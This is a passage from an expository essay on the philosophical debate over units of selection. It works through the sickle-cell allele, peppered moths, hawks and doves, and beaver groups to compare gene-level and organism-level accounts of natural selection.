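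The comparison with a resultant force is more helpful. If two teams pull on a rope in opposite directions with 3,000 newtons each, the resultant is zero, which correctly predicts that the rope won't move but leaves out the tension that might snap it. The sickle-cell equilibrium is similar. Among 10,000 newborns there are about 7,901 AA, 1,975 AS and 123 SS, of whom about 790 AA and 99 SS die. Malaria removes 8.9 per cent of the copies of A, and sickle-cell disease removes the same percentage of the copies of S. The marginal fitnesses show that these losses balance, but the contextual fitnesses are needed to see each loss separately.

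But nobody calls a resultant force false or unreal because it is a sum. Nancy Cartwright even argued in 1980, in a paper that Sober and Lewontin cite, that when several forces combine, the components do not really exist. The comparison therefore supports a milder verdict than "artifact". A marginal fitness is a correct statement of a net outcome, and the mistake is to treat it as a list of what produced that outcome.

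Sober and Lewontin's reply to the remaining argument, from parsimony, is more general. They argued that it proves too much, because one can assign a coefficient to each allele in any selection process, whatever its causes. For this reason, Sober called averaging over contexts the "magic wand" of genic selectionism in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). If being able to describe a process this way showed that selection acts on genes, it would show this even for a process that takes place entirely between groups.

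Imagine ten equally large flocks of birds. In five of them, 80 per cent of the alleles at some locus are B. That is enough for a flock to keep a joint lookout, so 90 per cent of its birds survive. In the other five, 20 per cent of the alleles are B, no birds keep watch, and 50 per cent survive. Four-fifths of all copies of B are in the flocks with a lookout, so the marginal fitness of B is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, against 0.58 for the alternative allele. B therefore becomes more common, and we can predict by how much from these figures. But within each flock, birds with B survive at the same rate as birds without it.

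Williams thought that biologists had to find out whether groups are ever selected in this way, and that they had usually been wrong to think so. If the parsimony argument were sound, a table of allele fitnesses would have settled the question in advance. López Beltrán answers that the central claim of genic selectionism is that lasting change requires alleles that make a difference to the traits under selection, at whatever level those traits occur, and that parsimony was never central to it. The flocks satisfy that claim, since they keep watch only when B is common. But the claim is about replicators and heredity, so Sober and Lewontin can accept it and still maintain that the flocks are what predators spare or destroy.

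This last argument applies to contextual fitness as well as marginal fitness. We can assign B a fitness of 0.9 in a watchful flock and 0.5 in an unwatchful one as easily as we can assign S a fitness of 1 beside A, and the figures will be exact and complete. But the existence of these figures, like that of the average, doesn't show that the allele is the cause.

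## Must a gene push the same way in every context?

Biologists can assign a fitness to an allele in any selection process, so Sober and Lewontin needed a further condition for an allele to count as a cause. Under their condition, here called the uniform-effect condition, there is selection for an allele only if having it pushes survival or reproduction in the same direction in every causally relevant context.

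The condition allows the size of a gene's effect to vary between contexts, but not its direction. If a copy of S lowered survival by 0.17 beside an A and by 0.05 beside another S, there would still be selection against S. In the malarial population, the direction changes: replacing an A with an S adds 0.1 to the chance of survival if the other allele is A, and subtracts 0.8 if it is S. By this condition, there is no selection for or against S. There is selection for the genotype AS, however, if its survival advantage over AA and SS holds whatever else differs between people.

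Sober and Lewontin called this uniformity a "limiting ideal". A real gene occurs alongside thousands of combinations of other genes, and it would be surprising if none of them reversed its effect. The term "limiting ideal" suggests that a gene can fall a little short and still count, but it doesn't specify how far short.

### Comparing like with like

In *The Nature of Selection*, Sober based the condition on a general theory of causes. Philosophers had developed theories of probabilistic causality for causes that do not guarantee their effects, as smoking does not guarantee lung cancer. The simplest such theory, that a cause makes its effect more probable, wrongly counts carrying matches as a cause of lung cancer, because people who carry matches get it more often. Comparing people who are alike in the other causes of cancer avoids this error, since carrying matches makes no difference to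 the risk among either smokers or non-smokers.

Sober's account requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every such context, a requirement known as contextual unanimity. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a weaker version in 1980, under which the cause must raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none.

Unanimity requires that comparisons hold other causes fixed and that the results agree across contexts. The first requirement alone rules out the matches as a cause. It also rules out M, the neutral variant that always accompanies S, and allele B, which made no difference to survival within any of the ten flocks of birds.

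None of these verdicts requires the results to agree across contexts. Adding that requirement matters for something like S, which has an effect with either partner but a different kind of effect with each. The requirement therefore needs its own justification, and critics of the uniform-effect condition focused on it.

### A lethal gene and its suppressor

Sober and Lewontin allowed that selection can act on a single gene even when its effect depends on another gene. Their example is a lethal gene that a gene at a different locus can suppress. The lethal gene kills organisms that lack the suppressor and has no effect on those that have it. Because it harms some of its bearers and never helps any, there is selection against it. If context sensitivity alone were enough to place selection at a higher level, there would be hardly any genic selection, or any selection of organisms either, since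 a trait's effect on an organism depends on the organism's surroundings.

The example fits Skyrms's version of the theory better than the strict one, because the lethal gene has no effect in organisms with the suppressor. A small change to the example creates a problem for both versions. Suppose that one organism in twenty has the suppressor, and that the gene raises survival in those organisms by one percentage point. It still kills nineteen in twenty of its bearers. Taken literally, both versions now imply that there is no selection against the gene, which is hard to believe.

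Treating uniformity as a limiting ideal avoids this result by tolerating exceptions in rare contexts. But when S has a frequency of 0.01, 99 of every 100 copies are paired with an A, a combination in which S is beneficial, so the same tolerance would let S count as favoured. Letting the frequency of a context decide whether an exception matters is close to averaging across contexts.

Whether a gene meets the condition also depends on which organisms we count as part of the same selection process. Suppose a gene for thick fur helps mice on a mountain and harms mice in the valley. If the mountain and the valley have separate selection processes, the gene has a uniform effect within each, with selection for it on the mountain and against it in the valley. If all the mice belong to one process, the gene fails the condition. The fur has the same effects either way, so the condition cannot determine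 where one process ends and another begins.

### Dark moths in a patchy wood

The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher used this dependence to argue against the uniform-effect condition in *The Return of the Gene* (1988). Their example is the peppered moth, whose dark form spread in English woods blackened by soot, where birds found dark moths harder to see than pale ones. A polluted wood may still contain clean patches, where dark moths are easier to see. The condition therefore implies that there is no selection for dark colour in the wood, though biologists would say that there is.

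Suppose dark moths have a 0.6 chance of surviving on sooty trees and pale moths 0.4, with the figures reversed on clean trees. If nine-tenths of the moths of each colour rest on sooty trees, the overall chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 for dark moths and 0.42 for pale moths. Dark colour will spread through the wood because it raises the moths' overall chance of survival, even though it lowers the chance for the tenth that rest on clean trees.

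A defender of the condition can split the population, so that selection favours dark colour among moths on sooty trees and opposes it among moths on clean ones. Sterelny and Kitcher doubted that the splitting could stop there. A clean patch may contain a shaded trunk on which a dark moth is safe, and a bird may approach a sooty tree from an angle at which it sees the dark moth first. Each reversal requires another split, and the process may end only when each class contains a single moth. A theory of selection is supposed to compare organisms that have a trait with organisms that lack it, which is impossible within a class of one.

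We could stop earlier by asking whether the organisms stay put. If moths that hatch in a clean patch live and breed there, we have grounds to treat the patch as a separate process. If every moth settles on a new tree each day, whatever its colour, they all face the same mixture of risks, and the wood is a more natural unit. This rule is sensible, but it does not help Sober and Lewontin with S. Random mating gives each allele a new partner every generation, much as the moths get a new tree each day. If mixing makes the wood one process in which an average advantage counts as selection for dark colour, the critics can ask why mixing should not do the same for alleles.

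The spread of dark moths does not make the trees cleaner, so the moths' average advantage stays at 0.16. But as S spreads, it changes the mixture of partners, which reduces its advantage. The average is therefore a better guide to the long-term future of the moths than to that of S. In both cases, though, the advantage in a given generation comes from what the trait does to its bearers.

### The exchange of 1990

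Sober replied in *The Poverty of Pluralism* (1990) that Sterelny and Kitcher's criticisms of his account were mistaken and that they had misunderstood the biological question. He had used probabilistic causality to make that question precise. The question is how a trait evolved, for example whether keeping a lookout spread because it helped the birds that did it or because it helped their flocks. These are different histories, and a pluralist can describe both in terms of genes without saying which one occurred.

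This is a good defence of the question but a weaker defence of the condition, because a biologist can tell the two histories apart without requiring a cause to act in the same direction everywhere. Comparing birds within a flock and then comparing flocks is enough.

Kitcher, Sterelny and the philosopher C. Kenneth Waters replied in *The Illusory Riches of Sober's Monism* (1990) that a selection process can have several equally adequate descriptions, and that recognising this would let people stop quibbling over the real unit of selection. They also maintained that genic descriptions identify causes, not just outcomes, for every selection process, in part because other alleles can count as a gene's environment. Sober's condition alone could not refute this, because they did not accept that a cause needs a uniform effect. But as the flocks make clear, a process can have several adequate descriptions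 without each of them identifying causes. The two sides needed another way to tell a causal average from one that only reports an outcome.

### An average that measures an effect

In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo. If more patients survive with the drug, the researchers conclude that it improves survival on average. That conclusion can be right even if the drug kills a few patients with an unusual allergy. In *Probabilistic Causality Emancipated* (1984), the philosopher John Dupré made a similar point against contextual unanimity. He argued that smoking would still be a cause of lung cancer if a rare physiological condition made it protective for a few people. On this view, a cause may have opposite effects in different contexts, provided that it makes a difference on average between groups that are otherwise alike. The view fits James Woodward's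 theory that causes are things one could change to change an outcome.

For sickle-cell haemoglobin, the trial would pick copies of A at random among newly fertilised eggs and replace each with an S. If the frequency of S is 0.01 and mating is random, 99 per cent of the chosen copies are paired with an A and 1 per cent with an S. The mean effect on survival is 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 0.8 = +0.091. The marginal fitnesses at that frequency, 0.992 for S and 0.901 for A, also differ by 0.091.

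The two figures agree at every frequency. With p and q as the frequencies of A and S, and w1, w2 and w3 as the fitnesses of AA, AS and SS,

W_S − W_A = (p·w2 + q·w3) − (p·w1 + q·w2) = p·(w2 − w1) + q·(w3 − w2)

The left-hand side is the difference in survival between existing S copies and existing A copies. The right-hand side is the mean effect of replacing an A with an S. The difference in marginal fitness therefore measures the average effect experimenters would observe if they made that replacement.

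At the equilibrium frequency of 0.111, the mean effect is zero. Suppose an experimenter replaced 900 random copies of A with S, each in a different fertilised egg. About 800 of the replaced copies would have been paired with another A, and 80 more of those people would survive. The other 100 would have been paired with an S, and 80 fewer of those people would survive. The average of zero is correct, even though the replacements would have saved 80 people and killed 80 others.

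At an S frequency of 0.3, the mean effect is −0.17. S has the same effect in the second imagined population, where each copy lowers survival by 0.17 regardless of the allele it is paired with. In the malarial population, replacing another allele with S never changes an individual's survival by that amount. The average is causal in both populations, but it predicts the allele's effect on a particular newborn only in the second.

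### What random mating contributes

The equality holds because, under random mating, a copy of A and a copy of S have the same chance of being paired with each kind of partner. Random mating serves the same purpose here as random assignment in a drug trial. If copies of S tended to have different partners from copies of A, any difference in survival between A and S would come partly from the partners.

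The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher had separate names for the two quantities. He calculated an allele's "average excess" by dividing a population into two portions, each made up of one homozygote and half of the heterozygotes, and taking the difference between their averages. When the trait is fitness, this is the difference between the alleles' marginal fitnesses. The "average effect" was the change that would follow from substituting one allele for another. Lee and Chow (2013), in *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect*, argue that Fisher meant the two terms to separate correlation from causation.

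Fisher also defined the average effect statistically, as the slope of the line that best fits a measurement to the number of copies of an allele. Falconer (1985), in *A note on Fisher's 'average effect' and 'average excess'*, took the substitution to mean replacing copies chosen at random, and found that this definition fails when mating is not random. Lee and Chow reconcile the definitions by taking seriously a restriction that Fisher attached to the experiment, that it should happen "without change in the environment, or the mating system". The experimenter must balance the substitutions so that alleles go on combining into genotypes by the same rule. If P and R are the frequencies of the two homozygotes and Q is half the frequency of the heterozygotes, the quantity to hold fixed is

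λ = Q² / (P·R)

which equals 1 under random mating. To keep it fixed, substitutions that turn the first homozygote into a heterozygote and substitutions that turn a heterozygote into the second homozygote must occur in the ratio P(Q + R) to R(P + Q).

In their example, a population has 40 individuals of the first homozygote, 40 heterozygotes and 20 of the second homozygote. Changing a first homozygote into a heterozygote adds 3 units to some measurement, and changing a heterozygote into a second homozygote subtracts 2. Keeping λ constant requires four substitutions of the first kind for every three of the second, so seven substitutions add 4 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 6 units, an average effect of 6/7. This is also the slope of the best-fitting line. Replacing copies at random would instead give an average of 4/3, because it would turn too few heterozygotes into homozygotes to keep λ constant.

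With the sickle-cell fitnesses, the choice of average can change the sign. The table compares a randomly mating population with an imaginary one that has more homozygotes because it inbreeds heavily. S has a frequency of 0.1 in both.

| | Random mating | Heavy inbreeding |
|---|---|---|
| AA, AS and SS per 10,000 newborns | 8,100, 1,800, 100 | 8,550, 900, 550 |
| Marginal fitness of S minus that of A | +0.01 | −0.345 |
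| Mean effect of replacing a random A with S | +0.01 | +0.055 |
| Fisher's average effect | +0.01 | −0.23 |

In the inbred population, S is declining quickly because more than half its copies are in people with sickle-cell disease. Yet 95 per cent of the copies of A are paired with another A, so replacing a random A with an S would improve its bearer's chances of survival. Raising the frequency of S while keeping the inbreeding pattern would lower average survival, because 11 of every 30 substitutions would have to turn an AS into an SS. The two experiments measure different effects of S. The difference of −0.345 correctly predicts how the allele's frequency changes, but neither experiment would produce that figure.

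*The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* defends Fisher's choice to hold the pattern of combination fixed, which may seem arbitrary because selection usually changes that pattern. It draws on an example from Fisher's own work on experiments. A fertiliser may change the purity of the sugar in beets both directly and by changing the weight of the roots. An experimenter can reasonably ask what the fertiliser would do if the roots kept the weight they would have had without it. Fisher treated the pattern in which alleles combine as part of the environment, and outside events can also change it, for example when a barrier to mating forms between two parts of a population.

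Random mating does not remove every source of error. Lee and Chow point out that mutating an inert marker gene should leave an organism unchanged, however closely the marker is associated with a gene that matters. The variant M is such a marker, so its marginal advantage when rare is not an average effect of M. The comparison would also be unfair if people with S happened to live where food was better. Giving allele B to one randomly chosen bird in a large flock would barely alter its chance of survival, although the marginal fitness of B exceeds its rival's by 0.24. A biologist can therefore abandon the uniform-effect condition without accepting every average as a cause.

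### From effects to mechanisms

Stuart Glennan also rejects contextual unanimity, but he does not replace it with an average. In *Contextual Unanimity and the Units of Selection Problem* (2002), he argues that philosophers should instead explain causation in terms of mechanisms, and he examines the units of selection in this way. He describes Sober and Lewontin as requiring a unit of selection to make a "context-independent contribution to fitness". Their own condition was weaker, since it allowed the lethal gene to have no effect when its suppressor was present. His objection to unanimity still applies to them, because they did require the direction of a gene's effect to stay the same.

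Sickle-cell disease shows why knowing the mechanism might be more informative than either test. Every working copy of S leads cells to make the same altered haemoglobin. In people with one copy, the altered form makes up less than half of the haemoglobin in their red cells, which is usually too little to deform the cells but enough to give some protection against malaria. In people with two copies, it makes up most of the haemoglobin, and when oxygen runs low it sticks together in long fibres that deform the cells. S therefore has the same effect on the protein in both groups but opposite effects on survival. The amount of altered haemoglobin in the cells can explain both the +0.1 and the −0.8, and that amount depends on the partner allele as well as on S.

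## Can other genes count as a gene's environment? Sterelny and Kitcher's reply

S protects people only where there is malaria, but everyone still counts the protection as an effect of S and malaria as part of the environment. In *The Return of the Gene*, Sterelny and Kitcher proposed treating the partner allele the same way. A copy of S then has one effect in the environment "beside an A" and the opposite effect in the environment "beside an S", just as thick fur has opposite effects on a mountain and in a valley.

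Critics of Dawkins had complained that no gene produces a trait unaided. Sterelny and Kitcher answered by defining a gene "for" a trait relative to a particular partner allele and a standard environment. An allele is for a trait if organisms with that pair of alleles, in that environment, have the trait. The same allele can therefore be for different traits with different partners. In a malarial region, S is an allele for resistance to malaria when paired with A, and for sickle-cell disease when paired with another S.

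### Sickle-cell disease, one allele copy at a time

To describe selection at the haemoglobin locus this way, a biologist first has to reread the genotype fitnesses. Suppose that every adult, whatever its genotype, has ten offspring. An AS adult passes S to five of them on average and A to the other five. An SS adult passes S to all ten, but it has two copies of S, so that is again five per copy. Any copy that reaches adulthood can therefore expect the same number of descendants, and only the chance of reaching adulthood varies. The fitness of 1 for the genotype AS is also the expected copying, on a relative scale, of an S beside an A and of an A beside an S. The 0.2 for SS is the expected copying of an S beside another S. (This works only if each allele gets into half of the sperm or eggs, a rule that outlaw genes break.)

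The allele frequencies also acquire a second meaning. Under random mating, the chance that a copy's partner is an S equals the frequency of S in the population. A frequency of 0.3 therefore means both that 30 per cent of the copies are S and that 30 per cent of the copies are in the environment "beside an S". For 10,000 newborns, who have 20,000 copies between them, the account looks like this:

| | Beside an A | Beside an S |
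|---|---|---|
| Copies of A among newborns | 9,800 | 4,200 |
| Copies of S among newborns | 4,200 | 1,800 |
| Copies of A among survivors | 8,820 | 4,200 |
| Copies of S among survivors | 4,200 | 360 |
| S as a share of newborn copies | 30% | 30% |
| S as a share of surviving copies | 32.3% | 7.9% |

The survivors have 13,020 copies of A and 4,560 of S, the same totals as in the count by genotype. S becomes more common among the copies beside an A and much less common among those beside an S. Its effect has a single direction in each environment, so the uniform-effect condition no longer rules S out once the copies are divided this way. In the next generation, only 25.9 per cent of partners are S, because selection among the alleles has also changed the environments.

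The 4,200 heterozygotes appear in both columns because their copies of S belong to the population "beside an A" and their copies of A belong to the population "beside an S." Each allele is the other's environment. On this account, the S in a heterozygote competes with copies of A in other people rather than with the A beside it.

This is strange, though not inconsistent. But mice on a mountain and mice in a valley die separately, whereas the death of a heterozygote removes one copy from each of the two populations of alleles. The number of surviving S copies beside an A must therefore always equal the number of surviving A copies beside an S. A gene-level account can include this as a rule about linked deaths, but the rule holds because the two copies are in one body, which lives or dies as a whole.

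A second difficulty is how much to count as environment. Every other gene in the body is a candidate, along with the weather and the food supply. *The social gene* also starts from one focal gene and treats everything else as its surroundings. It adopts the biologist Alan Templeton's suggestion to include only the causal components needed to predict or describe the change under selection. For S, that means the partner allele and malaria but not, say, the genes for eye colour.

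For the grasshopper *Moraba scurra*, the same rule gives six environments, because a Tidbinbilla chromosome can have either of two partners and any of three backgrounds on the other chromosome pair. From Lewontin and White's figures, replacing a Standard EF chromosome with Tidbinbilla raises survival in three of these environments and lowers it in the other three. Sterelny and Kitcher would count six selection processes where a biologist working with genotypes sees one. The arithmetic allows this, and their own objection to dividing a moth wood into ever smaller patches does not quite apply, because each of the six classes still contains many chromosomes to compare.

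### Hawks, doves and rare mimics

Sober and Lewontin had already considered the idea that the fitness of S simply depends on its frequency, and had distinguished real frequency dependence from a mathematical contrivance. Their example of real frequency dependence was mimicry. Some harmless butterflies look like a species that tastes bad, and birds that have eaten the bad-tasting species avoid both. While the mimics are rare, most birds learn to avoid the pattern. As mimics become common, more birds learn that butterflies with the pattern are good to eat, and every mimic is in greater danger. But a person with genotype AS has the same chance of survival whether S is rare or common. Sober and Lewontin concluded that the changing fitness of S came from the way geneticists calculate it.

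Sterelny and Kitcher compared S instead with the hawks in a well-known model by the biologist John Maynard Smith. Animals meet in pairs over food. "Hawks" fight for it, while "doves" only display and retreat from an attacker. A hawk does well against a dove, but two hawks injure each other. We can choose survival chances that match the sickle-cell numbers closely:

| | Partner or opponent is A, or a dove | Partner or opponent is S, or a hawk |
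|---|---|---|
| S allele | 1 | 0.2 |
| Hawk | 1 | 0.2 |
| A allele | 0.9 | 1 |
| Dove | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If 1 per cent of the animals are hawks and they meet at random, a hawk's average chance of survival is 0.992. If 30 per cent are hawks, it is 0.76. The marginal fitness of S has the same values at those frequencies and falls for the same reason. A hawk that meets a dove always has a chance of 1, and the average falls only because the mixture of opponents changes. The population settles with one hawk in seven. Biologists regard this as a standard case of frequency-dependent selection and don't call a hawk's fitness an artifact.

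The comparison answers the objection as Sober and Lewontin stated it. If an average were artificial whenever it changed while the figures behind it stayed constant, the fitness of hawks would be artificial too, and so might the fitness of mimics. Suppose that a mimic has a 0.9 chance of surviving an encounter with an experienced bird and a 0.3 chance with an inexperienced one. If 80 per cent of birds are experienced when mimics are rare, and 40 per cent when they are common, a mimic's overall chance falls from 0.78 to 0.54 even though its chance with each kind of bird stays the same. Whether fitness "really" depends on frequency therefore depends on how finely someone describes the encounters.

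The table shows one remaining difference between hawks and alleles. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk's chance of surviving is 1 and the dove's is 0.8, and one can die while the other lives. An S and an A in the same person both have a chance of 1, because both depend on that person's survival. According to Boucher's *Pluralism, realism and the units of selection* (2020), Sober and David Sloan Wilson associate this "common fate" with being an interactor. The cells of a beaver share a fate, so the beaver is an interactor. If a group of beavers shares the benefits of a dam, the group is an interactor with respect to dam building.

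By that standard, the body of a heterozygote is an interactor and the alleles inside it are not. But each allele can still make a difference to the fate they share. Dawkins's oarsmen win or lose as a crew, yet a coach can ask what would happen if he replaced one of them. So the hawk example shows that a fitness can be causal even though it changes with the mixture of partners, but not that S encounters malaria separately from the body it is in, the way an individual hawk encounters a dove.

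### Painted moths

Robert Brandon had a different reason for giving organisms priority over genes. He borrowed an idea from the theory of probability: one factor "screens off" another from an outcome if, once we know the first, the second tells us nothing more, while the reverse is not true. In his view, an organism's phenotype screens off its genotype from its reproductive success. If n is a number of offspring, then

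P(n | phenotype and genotype) = P(n | phenotype) ≠ P(n | genotype)

Experiments that alter organisms show why. Suppose again that on sooty trees dark moths have a 0.6 chance of surviving and pale moths 0.4, and that a single copy of an allele D makes a moth dark. An experimenter paints a fifth of the D moths pale. The unpainted D moths still survive at a rate of 0.6 and the painted ones at 0.4, so the overall rate for D moths is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If we know that a moth is dark, knowing its alleles doesn't help us predict whether it will survive, but if we know only that it has D, knowing its colour does help. If the experimenter could instead change the allele without changing the colour, the moths' chances of survival would stay the same, because the birds would see no difference. Brandon inferred that selection acts directly on phenotypes.

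Sterelny and Kitcher replied that painting a moth changes the environment of its alleles. D raises survival for an unpainted moth on a sooty tree, but no one should expect it to do so under pale paint. The inequality disappears once the environment is specified, because the chance of survival is 0.6 given D and no paint, 0.6 given dark wings, and still 0.6 given both. The phenotype seemed superior only because the comparison set a moth's full appearance against an allele in unspecified surroundings.

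The reply succeeds against the probability argument, but it makes the description of the environment depend on the phenotype. Paint, dye and coal dust have little in common except that each can change the colour of a moth. A biologist could accurately list the environments in which D is harmful on sooty trees without mentioning colour, but the list wouldn't explain why those environments belong on it. Brandon could fairly say that wing colour explains this. Sterelny and Kitcher could accept that, since they never denied that D affects survival through the wings.

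Screening off also proves less than Brandon needed. Whether a bird sees a moth screens off the moth's colour, because an unseen pale moth is as safe as an unseen dark one. By the same reasoning, selection would act on being seen and not on colour. Screening off identifies the cause closest to the outcome, but more distant causes are still causes. It doesn't help Sober and Lewontin either, who preferred the genotype as the level of selection for sickle-cell disease. The amount of altered haemoglobin in a person's red cells comes between genotype and survival, so it would screen off the genotype AS as well as the allele S.

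### Always available, never uniquely right

From these replies Sterelny and Kitcher concluded that a gene-level account of selection is always available but is not the only correct one, a view they called pluralist genic selectionism. Such an account is always available because, even when the fate of a body, flock or other thing matters, a biologist can group allele copies by the kind of thing they are in and record how each group fares. Sterelny and Kitcher contrasted this view with monist genic selectionism, and found both in Dawkins. By *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), he had written that his picture and the orthodox one are "equally correct". Pluralists of this kind can still have a practical reason to prefer genes because, as Boucher notes, changes in gene frequency let them describe every form of evolutionary change in the same terms.

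Sterelny and Kitcher went further and said there are no "targets of selection". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses that term for the levels at which selection acts to increase some property of the things at that level. Most participants in the dispute assumed that each case has a target, and argued over whether it was the gene, the organism or the group. Sterelny and Kitcher thought the question had no answer. In a passage Boucher quotes, they wrote that there is "no privileged way to segment the causal chain". He points out that they called this attitude a kind of instrumentalism, the view that a theory's terms may be useful without naming anything that exists.

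In the same passage, Sterelny and Kitcher refer to several maximally adequate representations of "the causal structure of the selection process". Their antirealism is therefore limited. They accept that malaria kills people and that haemoglobin fibres deform cells, and deny only that any one stage in the process has a special status as the thing selected.

Shanahan (1997), in *Pluralism, Antirealism, and the Units of Selection*, finds serious problems in this mixture of pluralism and antirealism. He argues that diagnosing them correctly allows for a better position, Inclusive Hierarchical Monism, which he thinks preserves the virtues of Sterelny and Kitcher's approach. The name suggests one correct account that covers several levels together. For sickle-cell disease, such an account might state that S alters a protein, that the two alleles together determine how much altered protein the cells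 contain, and that the person survives or dies as a whole. A pluralist could probably accept all of these statements. She would then have a single causal account in which alleles, genotypes and bodies each have a part, and the remaining disagreement would be over whether to call one of them the target of selection.

Sterelny and Kitcher's antirealist claim that selection has no target is probably right if "target" means the level that deserves all the credit, but their own reconstruction counts against it if "target" means "interactor". The number of surviving S copies beside an A always matches the number of surviving A copies beside an S, because the two copies in a heterozygote share a body and survive or die with it. That shared fate is a fact about the world, whichever set of fitnesses a biologist uses. Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, likewise rejects the claim that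 there are no interactors.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected to pluralism from the opposite direction. According to Boucher, he argued that gene-level and organism-level accounts differ in their factual claims, which observation can test, so they cannot be equally good views of the same facts. This is true of a gene-level account that contains only marginal fitnesses and is presented as a complete description of what is going on. But it is not true of the table of allele copies, because dividing an allele's surviving copies in each column by its newborn copies there gives the genotype fitnesses.

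Boucher argues that philosophers have to choose between realism and pluralism about the units of selection, but he does not recommend either. He examines two attempts to combine them, including one by Sober and Wilson. They say that biologists may describe one process from several perspectives, but that whether group selection occurred is a matter of fact. Boucher replies that their realism leaves no room for a real choice of perspective. His argument is persuasive if the rival descriptions are supposed to name different interactors for the same deaths, but less so if a pluralist does not dispute what the interactors are and says that S affects what happens to them.

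### When there are no groups to describe

If a partner allele can be part of a gene's environment, then so can a group. Sterelny and the philosopher Paul Griffiths took up this possibility in 1999, in the other attempt that Boucher examines, using an example about beavers. Some beavers help build dams and others leave the work to them. Suppose there are two groups of 100 beavers, one with 90 builders and the other with 10. In the first group, builders have a 0.8 chance of survival and idlers 0.9. In the second, which has a poor dam, the chances are 0.4 and 0.5. Idlers survive better in both groups, so the proportion of builders falls in each, from 90 to 88.9 per cent in the first and from 10 to 8.2 per cent in the second. Across the two groups combined, it rises from 50 to 58.5 per cent, because far more beavers survive in the group with the good dam.

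Sober and Wilson describe this as selection between groups overcoming selection within them. They think the average fitnesses, 0.76 for builders and 0.54 for idlers, hide both processes. Sterelny and Griffiths reply that a careful account of individuals can keep the two separate by recording both what kind of group a beaver lives in and what it does there. Most builders live among builders, so most of them have good surroundings. The group becomes part of the environment, as the partner allele did, and the four contextual figures contain everything Sober and Wilson's description requires.

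The move does not always work in reverse. In *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2006) says we can describe a population in terms of groups only if it divides into them in a non-arbitrary way, at least approximately. Some real biological relation must determine which individuals belong together and place each of them in exactly one group. Mathematically, it must be an equivalence relation, meaning that every individual stands in the relation to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if it holds between x and y and between y and z, it also holds between x and z.

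In the beaver groups, "affects the survival of" has all these features. Every member affects every other member and nobody outside the group. Godfrey-Smith contrasts this with a population on a grid in which each individual affects only its four nearest neighbours. There, x may affect y and y may affect z while x has no effect on z, so the relation does not divide the population into groups. Counting everyone linked by a chain of neighbours as one group would make the whole population a single group, with no other group to compete against.

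She could instead make each individual the centre of its own cross-shaped group of five. But then every individual belongs to five groups, and its survival counts five times. In four of those groups, three-quarters of the interactions that affect its fitness are with individuals outside the group. Suppose an individual's chance of survival is 0.4, plus 0.1 for each helpful neighbour, minus 0.05 if it helps others. A selfish individual surrounded by four helpers then has a 0.8 chance of survival. Each helper's other three neighbours are outside the group. If they are all selfish, the helper's chance is 0.35 and the group's average is 0.44. If they are all helpers, the helper's chance is 0.65 and the group's average is 0.68. Two groups with identical members in identical positions can thus have very different fitnesses because their members have different neighbours outside the group.

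Helping can still spread on such a grid. With these numbers, it is favoured if helpers have, on average, over 0.5 more helpful neighbours than selfish individuals do. Godfrey-Smith concludes more generally that altruism requires helpers to interact with other helpers more often than by chance, and that this can happen without any groups. Someone who infers from the evolution of altruism that groups must have competed is mistaken about the population.

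Sterelny and Kitcher can accept all of this, because they claimed only that the gene-level description is always available. But it limits how far the choice among descriptions is a matter of convenience. Whether a population has groups depends on who affects whom, which a biologist can find out by observation or experiment. The haemoglobin alleles meet Godfrey-Smith's requirement exactly, since "is in the same body as" divides all the copies at the locus into pairs. A biologist who describes sickle-cell disease by genotype is therefore using a division that already exists in the population. This does not prove that selection acts on the pairs, because Godfrey-Smith offers the requirement as necessary but not sufficient.

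Most real populations fall between the beavers and the grid. Godfrey-Smith allows for groups that overlap a little, and Birch (2018), in *Kin selection, group selection, and the varieties of population structure*, argues that kin selection and group selection differ by degree in population structure. He also holds that the processes can really differ even if the two methods are formally equivalent. Sterelny and Griffiths are pluralists about populations divided into groups but not about superorganisms, which are colonies so integrated that they work like one organism. Boucher calls this compromise unstable because it makes some interactors conventional and others real. Differences in population structure give Sterelny and Griffiths a factual basis for treating the cases differently, but if structure varies by degree, they cannot expect a sharp line between populations that allow a choice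 of description and those that do not.

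## Where do higher-level causes go in a gene-level account? Waters and Lloyd

A gene-level account of sickle-cell disease still includes the partner allele, but treats it as part of the selected allele's environment rather than part of what is selected. In *Tempered Realism about the Force of Selection*, Waters (1991) argued that this account describes the same causes as the higher-level account and only divides them differently. He had worked out the argument in his doctoral dissertation in the mid-1980s, before Sterelny and Kitcher published theirs.

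### Where the selected thing ends

Waters accepts that selection is a real force, but he rejects two assumptions that realists tend to add. One is that every selection process has a uniquely correct list of forces, each acting at a definite level. The other is that a selective force must satisfy what he calls the "Pareto-style" requirement on causes, which is Skyrms's weaker version of contextual unanimity. The S allele fails this requirement because it is beneficial when paired with an A allele and harmful when paired with another S.

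A biologist can treat a single S allele as the unit of selection, with its partner allele and malaria as the environment, or treat the pair as the unit, with only malaria as the environment. If the partner is an A, the fitness is 1 either way, but Waters points out that the first figure describes a single gene's propensity to succeed in a genetic environment, while the second describes a pair's propensity to succeed in a "less inclusive environment".

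People often divide causes this way. When a car skids on an icy bend, the police may blame the speed and treat the ice as a background condition, while the highway department does the reverse. They can still agree completely about why the car skidded. But there are limits on how causes can be divided. Malaria can't count as part of the selected thing, because children don't inherit it as they inherit alleles.

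Sterelny and Kitcher had drawn an instrumentalist conclusion from this freedom, that selection has no targets. Waters drew a milder conclusion. As Lloyd notes, he still thinks of selection as a force acting on a target. He holds that there is a correct answer about what the target is once someone has said where the environment begins, and that the correct answer differs depending on where it begins.

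Boucher thinks that no one can be both a realist and a pluralist about units of selection, and he counts Waters among the pluralists. He defines a realist as someone who holds that the things a theory refers to exist independently of anyone's mind. Waters can say this of S, the partner allele and malaria, but not of "the unit of selection" if that phrase is supposed to pick out one thing per process. "Tempered" is therefore a fair word for Waters's realism, which covers the causes but not a unique way of grouping them.

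The first of the two assumptions matters more to his case, because S meets the Pareto-style requirement once a biologist sorts its copies by partner. The biologist needs to reject that requirement only to call S a cause in a single population containing all the copies.

### Lloyd's objections

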